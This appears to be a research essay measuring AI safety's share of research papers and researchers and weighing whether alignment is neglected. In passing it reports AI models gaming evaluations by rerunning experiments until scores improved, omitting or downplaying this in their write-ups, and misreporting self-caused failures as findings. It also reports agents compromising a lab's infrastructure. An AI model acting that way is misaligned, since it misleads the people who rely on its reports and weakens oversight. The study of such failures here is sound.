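The rise from 2% to 3% is not reliable evidence of a trend, because ETO revised the corpus between the two editions. In the earlier edition, American authors had about 13,500 safety articles, or 30% of the total. In the later one they had 11,829, even though the new period replaced 2018 with 2024 and American output was growing, so the drop must come from a change in the data.

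Comparisons within one edition are safer. Safety makes up 4.5% of American AI articles and 1.5% of Chinese ones, although ETO leaves out work published only in Chinese. Robert Bosch, which makes car parts, is among the ten companies with the most safety articles because the definition of safety is broad. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from that list, which suggests that a company's articles are a poor guide to how much safety work it does.

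### Accepted papers at the three main conferences

A 2026 count used a much smaller corpus and a narrower definition. Its compilers had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. The model put each paper into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. Much of the work on bias and explainability that ETO includes therefore falls outside safety here. The model labelled 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety:

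| Year | Papers on safety | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

From 2019 to 2026, the number of safety papers rose 111-fold. The conferences grew 4.4-fold, so safety's share rose about 25-fold. The 111-fold and 25-fold figures are not very reliable, because adding three papers to the 2019 total, or removing three, would change both by a quarter or more. The growth since 2023 is based on more papers, and safety's share quadrupled in two years.

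The model also sorted the safety papers into 17 subdomains. Four of them contain 73% of the papers: interpretability (657), alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses (286). The smallest are control (9), strategy and forecasting (8), model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study them (5), biological risk (3) and the welfare of AI systems (2).

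Alignment alone accounts for an estimated 1,344 papers, or roughly 2.4% of everything the conferences accepted over the period. This counts the subdomains of interpretability, alignment training, scalable oversight, scheming and deception, agent foundations, and model organisms. Leaving out interpretability, much of which is basic science, cuts the estimate to 687 papers, or 1.2%. Even the lower figure includes papers on methods of training on human preferences that researchers may have developed mainly to improve chatbots.

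### Most of the growth comes from outside safety organisations

The compilers then searched the author affiliations and acknowledgements in the full text of the safety papers for links to safety organisations, training programmes and funders on a list. They had a language model check each match. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers they could retrieve had a link.

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to someone on the list. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%. Nine papers are too few to give a meaningful percentage, but the share for 2019 to 2025 combined was also higher, at about 450 of 1,350 papers, or a third. The safety organisations are publishing more every year, but other researchers have increased their output much faster. Papers with no link to anyone on the list account for 800 of the 945-paper increase between 2019 and 2026.

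The compilers estimate that they missed about 10% of the links to organisations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%. A bigger uncertainty is what "outside" means. A professor who has worked on interpretability for ten years with ordinary government grants, and never taken money from a safety funder, would count as outside. The result therefore shows that most safety papers now come from people whom the safety organisations neither employ nor visibly fund, though these people aren't necessarily new to the subject.

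The ranking of organisations depends on how the compilers assign credit. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, is credited with leading 48 papers, the Montreal institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The classifier applied a looser standard when crediting non-companies as leaders, which favours Mila in this ranking. If every paper with at least one affiliated author is counted, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the philanthropic funder acknowledged most often, in 120 papers. The next, the Long-Term Future Fund, is acknowledged in 10.

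### A third count, with error checks

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) classified 69,290 papers accepted from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences: four in machine learning, three in language processing and three in AI ethics. They wanted to show that safety research ignores harm to Black people, which required separating safety from ethics. They defined safety using frontier labs' published frameworks, which focus on misalignment, misuse and loss of control.

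Two models classified the papers in turn. The first, a cheap one, picked out anything that might be about safety or ethics, keeping doubtful cases. The second read those papers with longer instructions and dropped any in which the concern was only a side note. This cut the safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182 and the ethics papers from 5,202 to 4,226. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5%) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), while the share of ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%. In 2025 safety papers outnumbered ethics papers, of which there were 1,213, for the first time.

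Silva and Oduro also ran a model from a different family on samples of the papers. It agreed with the main model 98% of the time on which papers to keep at the first stage, and 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was more than a side note. One author then judged the disagreements. In 18 of the 30 first-stage disagreements, the main model had kept a paper that the author would have dropped, and in none had it dropped a paper that the author would have kept. On the side-note question, the author agreed with the main model in 29 of 34 cases. This check cannot catch papers that both models misclassified in the same way.

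This count puts safety's share at 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025, compared with 1.5%, 4.2% and 6.1% in the three-conference count. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because both projects used models from the DeepSeek family and nearly identical class names, and more than half of the papers in Silva and Oduro's corpus come from the same three conferences. If the shared definition puts a type of paper in the wrong class, both counts will have the same error.

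The definition may also inflate the growth in safety's share. Silva and Oduro count attacks on a narrow vision model as reliability research, but attacks on a language model as safety research. If a student switched from fooling image classifiers to fooling chat models in 2023, their new papers would count as safety research even if their methods and motives had not changed. Between 2020 and 2025, as machine learning as a whole moved towards language models, work on attacking or constraining models, a group that includes alignment training, rose from 18% to 60% of safety papers, while interpretability and related work fell from 56% to 33%. Some of the rise in safety's share is therefore probably relabelling, though none of these counts measures how much.

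### Why 2% and 8.3% can both be right

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) shows how much the count depends on the definition of safety, which here includes robustness and explainability. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords, and used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. This left 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 on both.

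Roytburg and Miller's safety total is not far from Silva and Oduro's 2,182, but the papers are mostly different. Silva and Oduro found 1,882 of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers in their own corpus. Their first-stage model had classified 27% of these papers as safety, 32% as general machine learning, 31% as reliability and 10% as ethics. The two projects agreed 81% of the time on ethics papers.

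| Count | Corpus | Years | Definition of safety | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, earlier edition | AI articles in English | 2018–2023 | Broad | About 45,000 | About 2% |
| ETO, 2026 edition | AI articles in English | 2019–2024 | Broad | About 56,000 | About 3% |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences | 2020–2025 | Broad | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences | 2020–2025 | Narrow | 2,182 | 3.1% |
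| Three-conference count | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | 2019–2026 | Narrow | 2,328 | 4.2% |

ETO's 2% is an average over six years that ended in 2023, whereas 8.3% is the share for 2026 alone. The three-conference table can be cut down to nearly the same years as ETO's. From 2019 to 2023 it gives:

(9 + 26 + 31 + 48 + 101) ÷ (2,701 + 3,669 + 4,674 + 4,998 + 6,619) = 215 ÷ 22,661 ≈ 0.9%

In the same period, safety papers made up a smaller share of papers at the leading conferences than of AI research as a whole, at least on these definitions. Timing more than explains the gap between 2% and 8.3%. ETO's figure for those years is higher probably because its definition is much wider.

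Safety's measured share also depends on the corpus. About a tenth of the AI articles in ETO's latest edition are medical, and researchers who use a standard neural network to read X-rays add to ETO's denominator but would seldom submit the work to NeurIPS. Separating the effect of the corpus from that of the definition would require applying the same definition to both corpora.

The definition of safety research affects its measured growth as well as its measured size. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counted papers on "responsible AI", a broad category that also includes fairness and privacy, at leading conferences. The number rose 29%, from 992 in 2023 to 1,278 in 2024. The three-conference count of safety papers rose 266% in the same year.

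The conference figures of 6% to 8% are the better guide to how much attention leading machine-learning researchers now give to safety. ETO's 2% to 3% is more useful for questions about AI research worldwide, such as how national research budgets are spread. Neither range measures the share of research that is specifically about alignment.

### What papers leave out

A conference count leaves out work that was rejected or published elsewhere, including preprints, workshop papers, technical reports and blog posts. Such work makes up a large part of safety research. Juric and colleagues noted in 2020 that a considerable amount of interesting work appeared only as preprints or in blogs and their comments, and that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its research. Roytburg and Miller deliberately excluded preprints, partly because many later become conference papers and would be counted twice.

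Conference counts miss some kinds of safety work more than others. Evaluations account for about a sixth of the full-time equivalents in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, but evaluations of dangerous capabilities are only 2% of the safety papers at the three conferences. Although the categories don't match exactly, a gap this large suggests that many evaluators publish their results in other forms.

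Company research is the hardest to measure. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* missed some relevant papers because it included only those whose titles matched chosen keywords or that the company's website linked to. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compared 59 posts on OpenAI's blog and 86 on Anthropic's with 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. It warns that a blog post on a company's front page and an entry in a list of papers are different things, so the resulting shares are weak evidence of which lab does more safety research. None of these methods detects work that a lab keeps to itself, and ETO points out that commercial research may never be written up at all. If labs are more willing to publish safety research than the methods behind their products, safety will make up a larger share of their published papers than of all their research.

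Safety's share of papers can also differ from its share of researchers. A university group of a professor and ten students might publish twelve papers in a year. If two of the students spend three months on an interpretability paper and the group does no other safety work, safety accounts for one paper in twelve, or 8.3%, but only half a person-year out of eleven, or 4.5%. If three students instead spent the whole year on a single alignment paper, the paper share would be too low.

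Many authors seem to contribute to the field only briefly. The safety and ethics papers that Roytburg and Miller studied have 20,690 authors, of whom 78% appear on only one paper. Of the 9,634 authors whose papers were all on safety, 1,233 had written more than one. Some of the others are students who have just started and will write more, and some are specialists in statistics or hardware who helped a colleague once. Researchers can't tell these groups apart from publication lists, but they could use the lists to find academics to survey about how they divide their time.

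## Comparing alignment with capabilities research and judging whether it is neglected

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, published an essay arguing that far fewer people work on alignment than outsiders assume. He estimated that the world had about 100,000 capabilities researchers and 300 alignment researchers, a ratio of roughly 300 to 1. The imbalance appears much smaller in the conference counts, where ICLR and ICML together accepted about 11 other papers for every safety paper in 2026. Most of the difference arises because the two ratios are three years apart, and the rest because the first counts researchers and the second counts papers.

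### Where the 100,000 and the 300 come from

Aschenbrenner based the 100,000 figure on attendance at a single conference. About 30,000 people attended ICML in 2021, and he thought it plausible that at least 100,000 people were doing research on machine learning or AI in total. ICML was online that year, so attending required no travel, and some attendees must have been students or engineers who only wanted to listen. But plenty of researchers didn't attend, and his figure was close to one from a few years earlier, when Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, estimated in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI in 2020.

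The figure of 100,000 is reasonable for everyone who does research on AI, but too high for capabilities researchers, the term Aschenbrenner used when he stated the ratio. The larger group also includes people who use standard networks to read X-rays, people who study bias, and the 300 safety researchers.

He took the 300 from a recent estimate of full-time technical AI safety researchers, and thought it plausible on a generous count. McAleese reached the same number in 2022, and both figures cover safety research in general. The 300 are also full-time equivalents, while the 100,000 are people, many of whom also teach or build products. If the 100,000 spend half their working time on research, the ratio falls to 167 to 1.

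Other choices move the ratio much further:

| What the ratio compares | Numbers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers to safety researchers, as Aschenbrenner had it | 100,000 to 300 | 333 to 1 |
| ICML attendees in 2021 to safety researchers | 30,000 to 300 | 100 to 1 |
| AI researchers to a current estimate of safety researchers | 100,000 to 1,000 | 100 to 1 |
| AI researchers to the theorists in McAleese's 2025 table | 100,000 to 12 | 8,333 to 1 |
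| Other staff to safety staff at four frontier labs, 2026 | 10,627 to 373 | 28 to 1 |
| Other papers to safety papers at the main conferences, 2022 | 4,950 to 48 | 103 to 1 |
| Other papers to safety papers at the main conferences, 2026 | 10,980 to 999 | 11 to 1 |

The figure of 8,333 to 1 is misleading because it defines alignment researchers narrowly but the group they are compared with broadly. For someone worried about systems more capable than their supervisors, the more relevant comparison is with the people building such systems, most of whom work at frontier labs. If a third of the roughly 11,000 staff at the four labs in the table do capabilities research, which is a guess, there are about 3,700 capabilities researchers. That would be 10 for each member of safety staff on Olson's count, or 43 for each safety researcher on McAleese's much stricter count.

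### From 300 to 1 to 11 to 1

In 2022, the year of McAleese's count of 300, the three main conferences accepted 103 other papers for every safety paper. Papers therefore gave a ratio about a third as large as Aschenbrenner's even then, and growth in safety's share since 2022 accounts for the rest of the gap:

from people worldwide to conference papers: 333 ÷ 103 ≈ 3.2

from 2022 to 2026: 103 ÷ 11 ≈ 9.4

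both together: 3.2 × 9.4 ≈ 30

The factor-of-three difference between people and papers is not surprising, because many of the 100,000 people never publish at these conferences and a safety paper can take much less than a year of someone's time.

The factor of nine needs careful interpretation. Between 2022 and 2025, safety papers rose from 48 to 744, while the number of full-time safety researchers perhaps doubled or tripled. Most of the new papers came from authors with no visible link to a safety organisation, whom the headcounts largely miss. Some of the growth is probably relabelling. Machine-learning researchers are paying more attention to safety, but the number of people who make it their main work has grown much less.

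The ratio of 11 to 1 also covers all safety research, not just alignment. About 58% of the safety papers at these conferences since 2019 are on alignment if interpretability counts, and about 30% if it doesn't. If those shares hold for 2026, there were about 20 other papers for every alignment paper, or about 40 if interpretability is excluded. Some of those other papers are on fairness or reliability rather than capabilities, so the true ratio of capabilities papers to alignment papers is a little lower.

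### Growth, spending and computing power

If alignment grows faster than the rest of machine learning, the imbalance will shrink without deliberate effort. At the three conferences, accepted papers of all kinds rose about 35% a year between 2022 and 2025, while safety papers rose about 2.5-fold a year. But McAleese's headcount of safety researchers grew by only 21% a year, or 32% with a lower starting figure, which is no faster than the growth in papers of all kinds. If the number of AI researchers has risen in line with accepted papers, it grew from 100,000 in 2022 to about 245,000 in 2025, or 245 for each of 1,000 safety researchers. That ratio is probably too high, because AI tools help each researcher write more papers.

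Nobody publishes a clean comparison of spending on alignment and capabilities. Leech quotes an 80,000 Hours estimate from 2019 that AI safety received less than $50 million a year. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that SpaceX's prospectus records a computing contract with Anthropic worth $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. At that rate, $50 million would cover a little over a day of the contract. But the two figures are seven years apart, and Anthropic needs computing power to serve its customers as well as for research, including alignment research. A generous guess at current safety spending is $500 million a year, assuming 1,000 researchers who each cost $500,000. That is a thirtieth of the annual value of this one contract.

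Labs mostly keep secret how they divide their computing power between alignment and capabilities, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes one case in which safety concerns interrupted training. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that it used for training. Until 6 August, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning on its Astra models went to runs that tested safety and security improvements. On 7 August, OpenAI added further restrictions because of early evidence that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. The number of chips used for reinforcement learning on Astra models fell another 59% the following week, but researchers moved other models onto the free chips and made up about 85% of the drop. Restrictions on one capabilities project do not give alignment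 researchers more computing power unless someone decides to reassign it to them.

### The argument for neglect

To show that one more researcher would do unusual good in alignment, someone has to defend five premises:

1. Far fewer people work on alignment than on making AI more capable.
2. The imbalance matters, because alignment methods have to be ready before AI systems outgrow their supervisors.
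3. Researchers with other aims will not solve alignment along the way.
4. AI companies will not pay for enough alignment research themselves.
5. More researchers would make more progress.

Capabilities researchers outnumber alignment researchers under every definition in the table above. That alone doesn't show that alignment is neglected, because nobody has a good answer to what the right ratio would be, and many small subjects in machine learning don't need to be larger. The 1/N reasoning doesn't give the right ratio either, because it uses only the number of alignment researchers and not the 100,000 figure.

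The ratio matters because the number of capabilities researchers helps to set the deadline for alignment work. Suppose that aligning the first systems that people cannot supervise takes 6,000 researcher-years. A field of 1,000 researchers would need six years. If capabilities researchers build such systems in four years, that field will be 2,000 researcher-years short, while a field of 1,500 would have finished in time.

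That deadline could be close, since OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes the fear that AI systems able to improve themselves could quickly become too capable for people to control.

One objection is that researchers cannot do all of this work in advance because they need more capable models to experiment on. Christiano's view that lessons carry over from one generation of models to the next is a partial answer. But if some of the work has to wait for those models, trained researchers need to be ready when they arrive, and training takes years. The objection therefore supports training people early, though it weakens the case for rushing out results now.

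Aschenbrenner also saw the imbalance as a reason for hope, because alignment could recruit from the much larger field of machine learning. If 1% of his estimated 100,000 machine learning researchers had switched to alignment, the number of alignment researchers would have grown from 300 to 1,300.

### Work by researchers with other aims

Leech questioned the premise that other researchers will not solve alignment in the course of their own work. Some capabilities work makes current systems safer, and some safety work on current systems should help with much more advanced ones. His example of the overlap between safety and capabilities is robustness, because a system that breaks whenever its input is noisy is both less safe and less useful. Academic AI research is so large that even a small relevant part of it might match everything the safety organisations do.

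He wrote SR for the share of academic AI work that is relevant to controlling very advanced AI, and broke it down like this:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- C is the share of AI work that is on capabilities.
- S is the share of AI work that is on short-term safety, meaning the safety of current systems.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety.
- SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety, meaning the control of very advanced AI.

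The expression C × CS × SL is the useful by-product of capabilities research, and S × SL is the useful part of safety research on current systems. To see how the formula works, assume that C is 0.9, S is 0.02, and CS and SL are both 0.1. These values are only for illustration. With 90,000 academics:

SR = (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1) + (0.02 × 0.1) = 0.009 + 0.002 = 0.011

0.011 × 90,000 = 990 people

Leech then assumed that work on neighbouring subjects is 80% less effective than work aimed directly at the problem:

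990 × (1 − 0.8) = 198 people

When Leech was writing, an annual review of the field had counted about 110 AI researchers who published safety work in 2019. On these assumptions, academics who were not trying to solve the problem contributed more to solving it than the people who were trying.

The answer depends heavily on SL because it multiplies everything else. If only 1% of short-term safety work helps with very advanced AI, the 198 people become 20. Most of the credit, 810 of the 990, also goes to capabilities researchers, who would not expect to receive it. Leech warned readers not to trust the model's average results, and after reading the replies he concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

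Taken at face value, the argument weakens the case for neglect without eliminating it. Adding 198 researchers to a field of 300 lowers the value of one more by 40% under the 1/N rule, and adding all 990 without a discount lowers it by 77%. Even then, capabilities researchers would far outnumber alignment researchers. Leech himself thought that alignment's priority would probably not change.

Buck Shlegeris, who later co-founded the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, replied that alignment probably needs focused attention, because people trying to do something else probably won't help much with some of the core problems. He gave Leech's view of the relative contributions about a 30% chance of being roughly right, and guessed that the safety organisations and the people around them were doing about 70% of the work by value. If so, an 80% discount is too small. If 110 direct researchers produce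 70% of the value, the other 30% equals the output of about 47 such researchers. Spreading that over 990 people implies a discount of about 95%.

Shlegeris also used Leech's own examples against him. Leech had listed nine pieces of academic work relevant to alignment from the previous two decades, such as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers someone's goals from their behaviour. He had then mentioned two results from safety researchers in 2019 alone that seemed to him more important than anything on the list. Leech answered that the nine were only examples he happened to know, and that a proper search would find more.

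Another commenter compared alignment with animal welfare. Universities employ a huge number of people who study animals, and some of their work bears on whether farmed animals suffer, but it would be odd to conclude from this that animal welfare is not neglected. The comparison works because very few zoologists are trying to improve conditions on farms. It also suggests a test for alignment, which is how many researchers in a neighbouring field would change their plans if they learned that their work didn't help control advanced AI.

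Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, pointed out that related research helps with nearly every problem. Counting it lowers alignment's rank among causes only if alignment gains more from it than other causes do. Leech accepted this, but thought the total still mattered to anyone planning a safety career, who needs to know whether thousands of capable people are about to join the field.

His forecast has held up better than his estimate. He expected academic safety work to keep growing until it far exceeded the safety organisations' contribution, and by 2026 about 84% of safety papers at the main conferences had no visible link to those organisations. We can still only guess how much those papers help with very advanced AI.

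A different commenter thought that work on a relevant subject might be anywhere from 10% to 98% less useful when done for unrelated reasons. If the loss is near the top of that range, persuading a professor who studies robustness to choose problems with advanced AI in mind is worth almost as much as training a new researcher, and should be much quicker.

### What companies will pay for

Companies have commercial reasons to do alignment research. Nobody would buy a household robot that wrecked the furniture to minimise dust. Leech reports that the researcher Ben Garfinkel expects very strong economic incentives to do some alignment work, because developers cannot sell a capable system until they can give it the right goals. Training on human feedback fits this view because it made GPT-3 a much better product.

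A commenter on Leech's post who was installing AI models in hospital radiology clinics had the same experience with robustness. The models were so unreliable on unfamiliar images that the team had to build more models to check that each scan showed the right body part. The commenter argued that every large company that uses machine learning faces problems like this, and that donors were therefore spending too much on alignment work that firms would pay for anyway.

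The incentive is strongest for faults that customers can see. A customer who cannot tell a lawful supply-chain plan from one that only looks lawful will pay the same for either. The research group Epoch AI saw a milder version of this problem when it tested whether AI models could do machine-learning research without human help. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, struggled to make progress and began rerunning nearly identical experiments until chance improved their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

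A company that sells AI models that do research wants to stop them from misreporting their results, because customers will pay less for results they have to check themselves. It could train the models to report honestly. But if it only penalises the misreporting that its checkers catch, the models might learn to misreport in ways the checkers miss. Customers would be pleased for a while in either case, so outside funding is most useful for research on how to distinguish honest models from those whose misreporting goes undetected.

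OpenAI does not expect its own incentives to be enough. It writes that it cannot assume progress in alignment and safety will keep pace with more capable systems, and that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). OpenAI did pause reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, so a serious incident can make a company put safety ahead of its schedule. It used the pause to tighten security and add monitoring, which companies will predictably do after an incident. It is much less clear that they would fund work on theories of how to supervise systems far more capable than people.

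A shortage of people may also limit companies' alignment research. According to Aschenbrenner, about seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees worked on its scalable alignment team in 2023. He thought the company wanted to hire more alignment researchers but could find few great ones. If he was right, universities that train such people would add to what companies do, even where the companies are willing to pay for the research.

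The claim that alignment research is neglected is weak for work that improves current products and fairly strong for research that pays off only with much more capable systems. For each proposal, a funder should ask whether a frontier lab would do the work anyway within a year or two.

### Whether more researchers would help

An AI model is aligned in the ordinary sense if it reliably does what its developer intends, even if the developer's rivals hate the result. Some critics argue that alignment is impossible because people, companies and countries want conflicting things, so no AI system could serve them all. If alignment were impossible, adding researchers would not help, but this argument is about the more ambitious goal of serving everyone.

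Other arguments apply to the modest goal too. Even one person's control over a far more capable system might never be completely reliable. Control might also fail gradually, as each generation of AI designs the next and their goals drift. Similarly, people's goals are very different from those of their fish ancestors, although each generation differed little from its parents.

These are reasons for doubt, but neither proves that alignment is impossible. If alignment has a one in four chance of being solvable, one more researcher is worth a quarter as much as if success were certain. Under the 1/N rule, a field of 300 has a tenfold advantage over a field of 3,000, so another researcher would still be worth more in the smaller field. Finding out that alignment is impossible would also take alignment research, and governments would badly want to know. Partial success has some value too, since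 a model that misreports its results half as often is safer to use.

A more worrying possibility is that the problem may be solvable but nobody knows where to start. In 2016 MIRI published a research programme on aligning advanced machine-learning systems. Its researchers cared a great deal about alignment and had money to work on it. But Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained in a comment on Leech's post that, although they still looked at the problems from time to time, they mostly had not found them tractable enough to justify a heavy focus.

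Aschenbrenner thought the lack of progress was almost no evidence that alignment was intractable. He argued that all the effort spent on alignment up to 2023 would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so it was unsurprising that it had not solved a harder problem. This argument is convincing for experimental research, which was only becoming possible as models improved, but less so for theory, which needs no large models and which MIRI had pursued for years.

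He was also scathing about much of the 300 researchers' work. He thought some of it was theory with little connection to real models, and much of the rest would fail on systems more capable than people. He wanted more research that uses current models to test ideas that might work without human supervision. If he was right, new researchers will help only if they choose different problems from most of their predecessors.

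Total headcount can also hide shortages in particular areas. One of Leech's readers pointed out that some parts of alignment are substitutes, so neglecting debate does little harm if researchers are working on another way to supervise models. Other parts are complements, so progress on one cannot make up for failure on another. For example, a safe system may need both to have the right goals and to keep them on unusual inputs. McAleese's table lists 122 full-time equivalents on interpretability and 11 on control. If both turn out to be necessary, another interpretability researcher adds much less than one would expect from the total.

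### Counting researchers when AI agents do research

Every headcount so far rests on the assumption that people do the research. At the start of 2026, the typical researcher in OpenAI's research organisation used coding agents only modestly. In June, the organisation's AI agents began to run for more total hours than its staff worked, and by mid-August it was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour.

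The figure of 3.1 measures running time, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. It works out at 24.8 agent-hours for every eight hours that a person works, often with several agents running at once. An agent that spends six hours on an approach a person would have dropped after ten minutes adds six hours to the total. Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, described the figure as agents doing the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour, which is a much stronger claim.

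If an hour of agent time is worth a fraction q of an hour of a researcher's time, then a group of H people with OpenAI's level of use has the output of:

H × (1 + 3.1q) researchers

A field of 1,000 people would do the work of 1,310 if q were 0.1, and of 4,100 if q were 1. Nobody has measured q for research as a whole, and it must vary widely between tasks. OpenAI reports that agents have become more successful at the tasks researchers give them. But over six months, people had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Only a tiny part of what agents write is about deciding what to work on, and people still set the priorities and judge the results.

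The tasks that agents cannot do therefore limit how much they help. Suppose that agents take over everything that used to fill 60% of a researcher's week. The remaining 40% takes as long as before, so the researcher can do at most 2.5 times as much research:

1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5

If checking the agents' work takes half as much effort again as those remaining tasks, the gain falls to about 1.7:

1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 1.7

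Computing power is another limit. OpenAI's active experimenters ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since January 2025, but the company notes that it also had far more computing power than before.

Epoch AI's tests suggest that checking still takes a lot of effort. Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new training method. They compared the results with a method from a recent paper, which neither model had seen, that lets a model learn from its own mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the paper's improvement once Owen and Bye allowed for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none. Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training still could not fully match its results, which suggests that they have trouble both inventing ideas and carrying them out.

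For *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch's staff gave models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by the standards they use for each other's work. Models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

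The most recent paper, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026), found that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to check another model's research may not save much human time.

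These weaknesses may not last. The best models in the October test, including Fable 5.1, met 65% of Epoch's requirements on average, and Fable 5.2 met 82% in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

For now, agents probably help capabilities research more than alignment research. Researchers can usually measure automatically whether a model has become faster or better at mathematics, so they can let agents work on these problems overnight. They have no such score for whether a model is hiding something, and the agents investigating it may not report their work honestly. The imbalance in work done could therefore grow even if the ratio of people stays the same. OpenAI hopes it will shrink instead, since an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment.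 People who can choose good alignment problems and recognise wrong answers would then be more valuable, because each of them would direct far more work.

It would also make money for computing more important. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The same allowance would cost about $1 million a year for an academic group of seven, and about $91 million for all 604 full-time equivalents in McAleese's table. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that AI prices are dropping faster than those of any earlier transformative technology, so these sums should fall. Stewart also reports an upper estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models, so the number of agents would be a poor measure of how much research gets done. A survey of alignment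 groups should therefore cover their spending on computing as well as their staff.

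## Finding out why university researchers choose other subjects

Most machine-learning researchers say society should prioritize AI safety research more, yet few of them do any. Some may want to work on alignment but expect it to damage their careers, and a funder could help them by reducing that risk. Others think the work is premature or less important than what they already do, and a grant is unlikely to change their minds.

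### What researchers say about safety

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to 1,634 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2015, and 352 replied. One question was how much society should prioritise AI safety research, meaning research aimed at minimising AI's potential risks rather than improving its capabilities. In total, 47% wanted it prioritised more (35% answered "more" and 12% "much more"), 41% thought the current priority about right, and 11% wanted less.

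Support was much higher in later surveys from the same series. It reached 69% in 2022 (*2022 ai expert survey results*) and 70% in October 2023 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Of the 2,778 people who took part in 2023, 1,329 answered this question. Each saw one of two definitions of safety research, and answers did not differ significantly between the two.

It is easy to answer "more", because respondents don't have to say what society should do less of, or whether they would do the work themselves. Respondents also rate priority "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", so the baseline changes over time. Safety's share of conference papers grew by half between 2022 and 2023, and about as many researchers wanted more as before.

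In 2016, Grace and colleagues also showed respondents part of an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. In response, 70% said that it pointed to at least a moderately important problem. But when they compared the value of working on this problem now with that of working on other problems in the field, 63% called it less valuable and only 8% called it more valuable. Someone choosing a research topic has to make this second judgment, and most of these researchers would have chosen something else even without career pressure.

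In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 AI preprint authors to take part in the survey for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) and received 4,260 usable replies. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", let researchers answer in their own words, and sorted the answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. Alignment and control accounted for 4.0%, and existential risk for 3.4%.

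These figures and the results of the October 2023 survey can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because a person can think a catastrophe fairly likely and still worry more about something else. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of the survey's respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the survey treated researchers as forecasters and prompted them with the idea of extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticized the survey.

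The open-ended question is probably the better predictor of what people will work on, since a researcher has only one career and tends to devote it to a top concern. At most 7.4% of respondents named alignment or existential risk, and 4.2% of the papers accepted at the main conferences that year were about safety. By this measure, the gap between what researchers think is important and what they work on is fairly small.

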